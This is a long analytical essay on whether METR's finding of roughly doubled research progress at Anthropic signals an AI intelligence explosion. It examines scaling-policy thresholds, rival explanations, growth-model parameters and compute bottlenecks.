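Anthropic also uses a 2x pace as a formal warning line. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, defines a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the April 2026 version, which has two conditions. The company must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and it must be plausible that automation, rather than causes such as extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

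The current version, in force since July, uses a different baseline. As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The relevant estimate is therefore about 2x, which is roughly at the threshold. Under the April wording, which compares the actual pace with a hypothetical one in which AI plays little part, the relevant estimate is 1.7x, which falls short.

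Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share listing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's reading is reasonable, because the policy covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, and AI need only be a plausible cause. Her reading is weaker if METR's baseline period was unusually slow for Anthropic, which METR lists as a possibility, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained earlier rate.

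Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious. In the public version of its August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had produced a substantial speed-up, but put it at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate of just under twofold in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought an overall speed-up of more than twofold was plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

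The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the uncertainty is this large, but a reader of the public report would have thought the company was comfortably below its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

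### The share listing

Salvaggio points out that METR published its assessment about two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and investors may well pay more for a company whose products seem to be improving themselves. Salvaggio sees the idea of an intelligence explosion as one of the promises that sustain the AI boom.

Salvaggio also writes that Anthropic commissioned the report, which is misleading if it suggests that the company paid for it. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic invited METR in, and that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which are credits for running its models, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering.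 Losing this support would hurt an organisation that studies AI models, but free access and tokens are a much weaker tie than a fee.

The listing gives readers a good reason to distrust what Anthropic says about itself. It explains METR's finding less well, because in August, with the listing approaching, Anthropic publicly estimated a smaller acceleration than METR did. A company trying to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to do that. Anthropic could still have used its redactions to make itself look better, and outsiders cannot rule that out.

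### Other explanations for the steeper line

Some critics accept that Anthropic's scores rose faster but doubt that faster research is the reason. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a line of models larger than its Opus line. A larger model can score higher even if research hasn't sped up, and a one-off jump in size can look like a steeper trend when the graph has few points.

Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend because they continue the steeper trend. Adding the recent models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x, so the finding does not depend on them alone.

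dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways to test the point. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and are probably versions of the same underlying systems, so they add less independent evidence than their number suggests. But even after dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the slope that followed was 1.63 times the earlier one. It was 1.69 times when the new line began ten weeks later, to allow time for the better model to affect research. On dprkay's reading, the pace was nearer 1.5x for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2x. The error bars are wide enough that dprkay also considers it possible that the change is just noise.

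Two straight lines describe such a process only crudely. When Epoch AI tests whether AI capabilities have sped up, it also fits curves that steepen gradually. If progress follows a curve like that, the average slope over a year understates the pace at the end of the year.

A harder objection is that a new training method may explain the recent speedup. In autumn 2024 AI companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that reach a correct answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began rising about twice as fast at around that time, when AI agents were far too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025, and then by about the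 same amount. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

This would explain the doubling even if AI did not help with the research. It might also explain why the figure falls to 1.4x when METR includes all developers, since OpenAI's earlier speed-up would have raised the baseline against which the later one is measured. Anthropic's account supports part of the objection. In April, after interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research.

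METR replies that the causes changed over time. It accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025 and applies the 80% figure to the acceleration a year later. The reply is coherent, but it depends on redacted evidence. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes preferred a different explanation, which the published text redacts, revealing only that it was a factor other than AI.

There is only about a year of data since the break, but future scores should help to decide between these accounts. OpenAI's line stayed roughly straight after its slope changed in 2024. If Anthropic's does the same, late reasoning training will look like the better explanation. If it keeps getting steeper as AI takes over more of the work, METR's account will look better.

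### Graded tasks and paying customers

AECI measures success at tasks that can be graded, the kind companies train their models on. Salvaggio doubts that skill at such tasks carries over to everything else self-improvement needs, and this doubt applies directly to AECI. Even on graded tasks, tuning to benchmarks could exaggerate the gains.

A constant amount of tuning would raise scores both before and after October 2025 without changing the ratio of the slopes. To produce a false doubling, Anthropic would have had to tune its models increasingly hard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* similarly defends using the Epoch index to detect acceleration, arguing that a benchmark can miss important parts of real-world performance and still be informative about the rate of change. The finding is also supported by nostalgebraist's analysis, which shows the same change of slope in the public index,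 which does not depend on Anthropic's internal tests. However, models are getting near-perfect scores on more of the company's benchmarks, so the newest models, on which the finding depends, are the hardest to place on the scale.

METR concedes that graded tasks are only part of research, and says that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Coding and debugging are well specified enough that doubling the pace of improvement there would be worth a great deal to an AI company. But a doubled pace on graded tasks is weak evidence that models are getting better twice as quickly at choosing what to research.

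Revenue offers a check that does not depend on benchmarks. If models were improving twice as fast, customers might be expected to spend more on them, and slowing sales growth would be a reason for doubt. Sales growth was speeding up until the spring of 2026. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

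Much of that increase came from Anthropic's growing share of the combined revenue. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If the two started with equal revenue and grew steadily at 3.5-fold and tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 6.75-fold in the first year and about 8.3-fold in the second, although neither company had sped up. Combined growth would slow just as misleadingly if Anthropic's growth fell towards OpenAI's for reasons unrelated to its models, such as a shortage of computing power to serve customers.

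The rapid sales growth of early 2026 is therefore weak evidence for METR's finding, and a slowdown would be weak evidence against it. Todd adds that competition from open-source models can keep prices below what the models are worth to customers. Some of METR's most important data comes from unreleased models, which earn nothing from customers yet.

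## How could faster research feed on itself?

The faster pace that METR found at Anthropic will lead to an intelligence explosion only if it keeps rising, which depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets a company run more and better AI researchers on the same computers, and they find further improvements sooner. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The economist Charles Jones devised a model of this kind in 1995 to explain economic growth, and several recent attempts to quantify an intelligence explosion adapt it.

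### The growth model

Let S stand for software efficiency, so that when S doubles, a company gets the same result from half the compute. Let R stand for research effort and g for the growth rate of S. Then

g = c·R^a·S^(−b)

where c is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent a measures the gain from more effort. If a is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, software that is already four times as efficient improves only half as fast for the same effort.

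While people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it on a fixed stock of computers, doubling S would let a company run twice as many AI researchers. R would then rise in proportion to S, and g would vary as S^(a−b). Each improvement would bring the next one sooner if a is larger than b. Researchers usually express this condition through the returns to research effort, r = a/b, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

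The values in this table are invented. In every row, software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it every three months if the rate stayed constant.

| a | b | r | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | ten times higher after about 19.5 months |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | ten times higher after about 39 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | half as high after about 43 months |

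The top two rows have the same r, yet one takes twice as long as the other. When a is larger than b, the time to a tenfold pace is

t = 0.9 / ((a − b)·g₀)

where g₀ is the starting growth rate, here about 0.23 a month. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the date depends on the difference between a and b and on the starting pace. Someone who knew r exactly could still be unable to say whether a tenfold pace was one year away or three.

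The difference between a and b also determines how much room for improvement an explosion needs. For progress to become ten times as fast, software must become 100,000 times as efficient in the top row and ten billion times as efficient in the row below it. In the bottom row, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient before the pace halves. An r below 1 would rule out runaway feedback, but fully automated research could still change a great deal in a few years.

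The formula stops being believable near the end of an explosion. In the top row, the pace becomes infinite after about 21.6 months, only two months after it reaches tenfold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how much this result depends on treating the feedback as continuous. In practice, a company has to design, train and install an improved model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that the pace cannot become infinite unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large the gains per generation.

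In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, described an explosion with a shrinking generation time. If AI researchers took over the work of doubling computer speeds, each doubling would also make the researchers twice as fast. Doublings that took two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, would all finish within four years. Real loops have delays that are much harder to shrink, such as large training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. When the pace in the top row has risen tenfold, software efficiency is doubling every nine days. To keep up that pace with a new three-month run for every step, a company would have to make each model about a thousand times as efficient as the last. Companies can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

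Ord thinks an explosion would more plausibly have several phases. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the loop, settle at a fast but steady rate once the loop couldn't get any shorter, and level off as improvements ran out. That could still compress years of progress into months. A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence of a runaway. If growth is 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, that pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity, though it may look like the start of a curve that does.

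### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r from past progress without knowing a or b. If the pace has been steady, the growth in effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency tripled every year while effort doubled, r would be about 1.6.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought made this comparison before most of the recent acceleration. It estimated that the software efficiency of language models doubles roughly every six months, and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than the research effort behind it. Translation and game-playing systems improved faster than language models, though those analyses were rougher and covered shorter periods. Image recognition was slower,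 with efficiency doubling every 15 or 16 months. An analysis of algorithms of all kinds found that close to half of the families it studied had barely improved on large problems in several decades.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central values of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with language models highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold of 1, while the intervals for the other two fields run from well below 1 to above 2.

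Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a date by averaging the three fields, which gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Because a exceeds b by 0.39, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current rate. After about 17 months, the pace is ten times today's. Most of the speed-up comes late. Over those 17 months, software makes as much progress as it would in roughly three years at today's pace, and less than two months later the formula gives an infinite pace.

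The 17 months are much less certain than the claim that r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill say that they cannot determine a and b separately from their data, and that they hope the ratio is more reliable. They also consider a value of a above 1 unrealistic, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Chan and colleagues' 17-month estimate depends on the difference between a and b, and uses an a of 1.40. With r unchanged, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months if a is 1 and 32 months if a is 0.7.

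A faster starting pace could make the date earlier. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, but automation would presumably have sped up research by the time people left the loop. If progress were already three times as fast as today by then, the same exponents would bring it to ten times today's pace in four or five months. With r held at about 1.4, fairly modest changes in the other assumptions move the estimate from under six months to more than two and a half years.

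The data behind r are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas that come from elsewhere. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, which pass information past some layers of a network and owe a lot to work on computer vision. Including all the academic work that helped would probably make measured effort grow more slowly and raise r. They had only one average growth rate for efficiency in each field, so they had to assume steady progress. When they measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute instead of papers, their inputs gave an r of about 0.96. A rough adjustment for scarce experiment compute puts all their estimates below 1.

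Past estimates may also attribute to software some gains that came from more compute. Some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. If researchers invent such a method and the company then trains models on far more compute, the method's measured benefit is larger than it would have been with fixed compute. An explosion driven by software alone would not have that extra compute. Davidson (2026) accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this inflates r, but thinks the effect is small if companies compare models trained only a few months apart.

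In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its 2026 model on three times the compute of its 2025 model. The old methods would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to match it, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. When the company tests them at the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. This correction cuts the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson's reassurance also applies to companies' internal measurements, but the published estimates of r come from longer periods in which compute grew rapidly, so their bias could be larger.

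The three fields are a reasonable place to start, because they cover the kind of work that AI would take over. But people did that research, with ever more compute, and their numbers grew far more slowly than a population of AI researchers might. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the model has been used to explain growth of a few percent a year. The evidence makes an r above 1 quite plausible, perhaps even likely if compute is not a serious constraint, but it is too weak for us to choose between six months and three years.

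### Millions of AI researchers

Full automation could greatly enlarge the research workforce even before the feedback begins. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days every day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, Chan and colleagues put the workforce at between two million and 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

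The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher will cost about as much to run as today's systems. It might cost far more, since a hard problem may require much longer reasoning than the tasks in the test. A company that used every token for research would also have none left to sell. But even if these corrections cut the estimated workforce by 90%, it would still be enormous.

The automated workforce would then grow as software improved. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the fall to software. If software accounted for all of it, the same computers could support a hundred times as many automated researchers after about two years at the slowest rate, or eight months at the fastest. The number of researchers in the United States took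 seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

Nobody knows how much faster such a workforce would make progress. The growth model's estimate depends heavily on a. If a is 0.4, a workforce a thousand times larger raises the pace about 16-fold. At the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, it raises the pace about 16,000-fold at once. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to apply their exponents to a sudden jump in labour. Ho and Whitfill point out that no number of brilliant researchers could produce unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

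Running more copies of an AI system is also different from building a better one. Ho and Whitfill observe that endless copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that struggled to stay on topic, would achieve very little. Efficiency gains produce an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and Ord thinks "labour explosion" would be a better name for what most existing models of this process describe. A company could also use the gains to train more capable systems, but modelling that requires an estimate of how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce rises in proportion to software efficiency in this case too, and call the assumption "potentially questionable". It could understate the effect, because one exceptional researcher may have ideas that a very large number of mediocre ones would miss.

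### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

In a second argument, Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled to infer how much more productive AI must already have made the company's researchers. This labour uplift is how many times faster the researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it.

Progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which did not speed up, and partly from compute multipliers, which are improvements in method that give the result of more compute without using more. If the overall pace doubled, multipliers must therefore be arriving more than twice as fast. They must be arriving 3 times as fast if they supplied half of earlier progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. This matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and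 AI's share of it are both uncertain. These estimates assume that multipliers supplied a large part of earlier progress. If they had supplied only a quarter, they would have to arrive 5 times as fast.

Finding a multiplier takes labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and that the supply of experiment compute has not sped up. In the standard economic formula for combining two such inputs, the pace of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so increasing the pace two to three times requires four to nine times the labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute has about two-thirds of the weight. The pace would then rise only with the cube root of labour, and the same increase would require eight to 27 times the labour.

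Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Hiring offset the growing difficulty at the old pace but cannot keep up at double that pace, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra puts the AI uplift needed today at perhaps 10x, assuming the acceleration has lasted several months, long enough for harder ideas to matter. She says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. An uplift that stayed at 10x would not sustain the doubled pace for long, so the models have to keep getting better at research just to maintain it.

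The table applies Cotra's method to the range of AI-driven speed-ups that METR's estimates allow, assuming software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. It leaves out the extra labour that harder ideas require.

| Speed-up in overall progress due to AI | How much faster compute multipliers arrive | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.3x to 1.4x | 1.7x to 2x |
| 1.7x | about 2x to 2.4x | 4.2x to 5.8x |
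| 2x | 2.5x to 3x | 6.3x to 9x |
| 2.4x | 3.1x to 3.8x | 9.6x to 14.4x |

A 2x uplift would make AI a very good tool, while a 10x uplift would mean that Anthropic's researchers do ten days' work in a day, including the thinking and reading. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have helped the company as much as a 10x uplift would. METR's evidence is compatible with both figures, though the informal polls of Anthropic's staff weakly favour the higher one. The calculation also cannot show that AI caused the speed-up. If Anthropic's scores rose faster because the company started large-scale reasoning training late, the same doubling would require no labour uplift.

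If the uplift is near 10x and keeps growing, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It is naive because it assumes that the acceleration compounds, when r is supposed to determine whether it does.

### How fast and how far could it go?

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers whether METR's findings make compounding more likely. He holds compute fixed and divides the feedback into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. One weak link could stop the acceleration, even if the other two are strong.

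He changed his mind most about how much labour better models supply. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and over the same period the amount of useful AI labour seems to have risen much more than he expected. In the simple growth model, labour rises in proportion to software efficiency (S). If it rises faster, say as S^1.5, the condition for acceleration becomes 1.5 × r > 1, so even an r of 0.8 would be enough. This is probably the best argument that the published estimates of r understate the feedback.

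He became only slightly more confident that extra labour adds to total effort when experiment compute does not grow to match. He also became a little more confident that effort yields progress, since some of the recent speed-up seems to have come without additional effort. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise their confidence in this second claim by more than he did, because faster progress without extra labour or compute suggests that the same effort now achieves more. Sceptics therefore cannot ignore METR's finding unless they think that Anthropic's scores are misleading or that hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster.

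Davidson thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". He is less confident than the AI Futures Project, although Lifland and colleagues use a toy model of his as one of several methods behind their forecast. That model predicts superintelligence in about a year, which would put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but only if the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating through software improvements alone. For a reader who gives that condition even odds, the model supports no more than even odds on the date.

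Davidson illustrates the threshold for r with a chart in which software efficiency shoots upward five to eight months after full automation if r is high enough, and grows slowly if it is not. The numbers are again invented, but the chart shows why people who broadly accept the model can disagree sharply about what follows. Near the threshold, a small difference in r determines whether growth accelerates rapidly or stays slow.

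How far an explosion could go is even less certain than how fast. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. The size of the explosion depends on how much software can improve before then. In their calculation, software must become roughly 370 times as efficient before the pace of progress reaches ten times today's. If the methods behind current models allow only a hundredfold improvement, the pace would reach at most about six times today's, then fall.

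Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tried to estimate the limit using the human brain's efficiency as a reference point. Davidson interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than a brain and asked them to guess the size of each gain. He calls the results especially speculative. He has also accepted the criticism that the range was too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

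Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and his colleague Davidson, discusses one estimate of how far software could surpass the brain. The estimate is based on Chinchilla scaling, a rule that relates a language model's performance to its size and the amount of its training data. Applied to brains, the rule implies that the ideal one would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Tillman doubts the estimate, with good reason, because the rule comes from experiments on language models of ordinary proportions and may not hold so far outside that range. If the real limit is much lower than the estimate, an intelligence explosion could begin on schedule and still stop well short of superintelligence.

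## Could shortages of computing power or ideas stop the feedback?

An AI company that automates its research gains a vast number of researchers but no extra computers. The simplest form of the growth model ignores this, because it treats research effort as one quantity that rises with the number of AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the compute for running AI researchers, for their experiments and for training new models as separate inputs. A shortage of any of these, or of data or human labour, could weaken the feedback. The three uses of compute also compete, since a chip running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time.

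### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

Researchers can make more progress with the same computing power by choosing experiments better. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and ten of them lead to an improvement. If extra researchers chose the experiments so well that 30 succeeded, progress would triple. But at most, all 100 could succeed, so better choices could not raise progress more than tenfold.

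Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour and compute matter equally, a standard formula for research effort is

F = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where L is labour and K is compute for experiments, both starting at 1. When σ is exactly 1, F becomes the square root of L times K. The table shows how far research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

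| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | 2,550x | none |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 100x | none |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 5.3x | 10.9x | 16x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, compute never caps research effort, and the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r. If σ is below 1, compute does cap research effort, and progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves. The limit can still be high, since at a σ of 0.8 unlimited labour would raise research effort 16-fold, enough for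 a large but temporary burst of progress.

When σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if labour has enough weight relative to compute. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, labour needs more than 72% of the weight. Most estimates are lower. The model in Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) gives labour 55%, Cotra's calculation gives it half, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's spending gives it about a third. On any of these figures, the feedback behind Chan and colleagues' 17-month estimate would fade. It could continue if, as Davidson suggests, useful AI labour grows faster than software efficiency. If labour rises as efficiency to the power of 1.5, the threshold drops to 48%, and two of the three estimates exceed it.

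### What counts as an experiment?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. A company that can easily replace staff with compute will buy much more compute when it gets cheaper relative to staff. Compute did get much cheaper, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate came out at 2.58. By that estimate, a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion.

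The answer reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models. Those models grew so quickly that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as each unit of compute became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if extra researchers could not replace the experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

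The data are too limited to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, OpenAI's ratio of one to three in 2024. They applied it to every company and year, which assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments stayed constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. However, allowing for the size of the newest models completely changed the first estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were all that mattered. This is a modest reason to take the pessimistic version seriously.

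Companies already avoid many full-size experiments by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating. At OpenAI's ratio, a company's research budget pays for a third of a full-size run. If tests at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the same budget would pay for 333 of them. A fixed saving would raise the limit on experiments but not remove it, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues think they plausibly could, and note that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs.

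Small experiments mislead when a method works only at scale. In an invented example from Davidson, a network design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A researcher who saw only the small run might well discard it. AI could help by learning which methods improve with scale, but it would need some large runs to learn from.

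### Does better software free up compute?

Software efficiency has improved very fast. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and separated the gains due to training compute from those due to better software. According to Epoch AI's summary, a company needs about a sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability as it did the year before. Chan and colleagues take their starting rate, one doubling every 4.5 months, from this research.

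A sixfold efficiency gain could free a lot of compute for experiments. If a company uses 75 units of compute for training and 25 for research, then a year later it could train an equally good model with 12.5 units and use the other 87.5 for research. That would be enough for seven near-full-size experiments, up from a third of one. But the company's model would be no better than the old one. If it used the gain to train a better model, experiments at the new scale would take as large a share of its compute as before. Efficiency gains therefore do not relieve the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version, although a company could slow the growth of its largest models for a while and use the compute it saves for research.

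Some estimates of the efficiency gain are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up with an inefficiently trained model is easier than advancing the frontier, so sixfold is the safer figure for an intelligence explosion that has to produce new capabilities.

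Both sides can cite *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated their training compute. If companies can advance without ever-larger training runs, near-full-size experiments need not keep using more computing power. That would weaken the trend behind Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate.

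Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better methods can account for most of the gains even if finding them takes a lot of compute. His statement therefore supports the claim that software matters more than the size of training runs, but it is not evidence that software would keep improving at the same rate if the number of chips stayed fixed.

Anthropic's acceleration does not provide that evidence either. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half, compared with METR's 80%. In a simplified version of the calculation, labour and compute grow at the same rate. Labour then accounts for 55% of their combined effect in his model, and 55% of 80% is 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in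 training compute as a cause, but that does not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli's argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, so his figure depends on a guess about how much compute the company added.

METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz takes the assessment to mean that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. That is evidence against progress stalling soon, but it only partly supports the prediction of an explosion. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, and an explosion driven by software alone would have to continue without that growth.

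By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress also depends on investment in compute, so a slowdown in compute growth would proportionally slow growth in AI's time horizon. Because this assumption rules out a software-only explosion, the model cannot be evidence against one. The model also relies on time horizons having grown steadily from 2019 to 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that their growth accelerated by about 40% in October 2024.

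### The slowest task sets the pace

Automation can leave some steps of research as slow as before. Take a project that needs 100 days of work. If AI makes 90 of those days instantaneous and the other ten do not speed up, the project takes ten days. The whole goes ten times faster, and making the AI better at the 90 days' work cannot improve on that. The general limit is

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

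where f is the share of the work that becomes instantaneous. If AI did the 90 days' work ten times faster instead of instantly, the project would take 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3.

The limit already assumes that people move to the work AI cannot do. If 100 researchers each used to spend a tenth of their time on that work, they can now spend all their time on it and finish ten times as many projects. The limit also helps in interpreting Anthropic's figures. If Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work it leads and nothing else sped up, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times faster. So if AI accounts for most of a doubled pace, it must also be speeding up much of the other 74%.

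A tenfold limit would still allow an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, because five years of work at the old pace would take six months. The limit is a much stronger objection if AI cannot speed up a third of the work, because research could then go at most three times as fast.

How long the explosion takes depends on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a parameter, μ. When technology improves by 1%, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. If μ is 1, cutting that share from 10% to 1%, which raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold, takes about 3.3 doublings of the technology level, or 15 months at one doubling every 4.5 months. If μ is 0.5, it takes 6.6 doublings, or 30 months. Progress might speed up along the way, which would shorten both times. The model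 covers only the shortage of human labour, not shortages of compute for experiments.

Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 analysis by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could, in principle, overcome such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest. Today the most likely candidates are choosing research questions, judging messy results and reviewing the agents' output. These tasks matter most before full automation, because once AI does them, the remaining slow work is whatever takes time no matter who does it.

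### Training runs take months

The clearest example is training a large model, which can take three months or more. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for the run to finish and then test the result. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this wait, as Ord does, and also assumes that only part of each improvement may carry over from one model to the next. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar case in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) and expects a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

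The delay from training runs alone would not prevent the early part of an explosion. Six three-month runs fit into 18 months if a company starts each one as soon as the last ends. Achieving the 370-fold efficiency gain behind Chan and colleagues' tenfold pace over those six runs would be demanding but not absurd. Each model would have to be, on average, 2.7 times as efficient as the one before, compared with about 1.6 times at today's rate.

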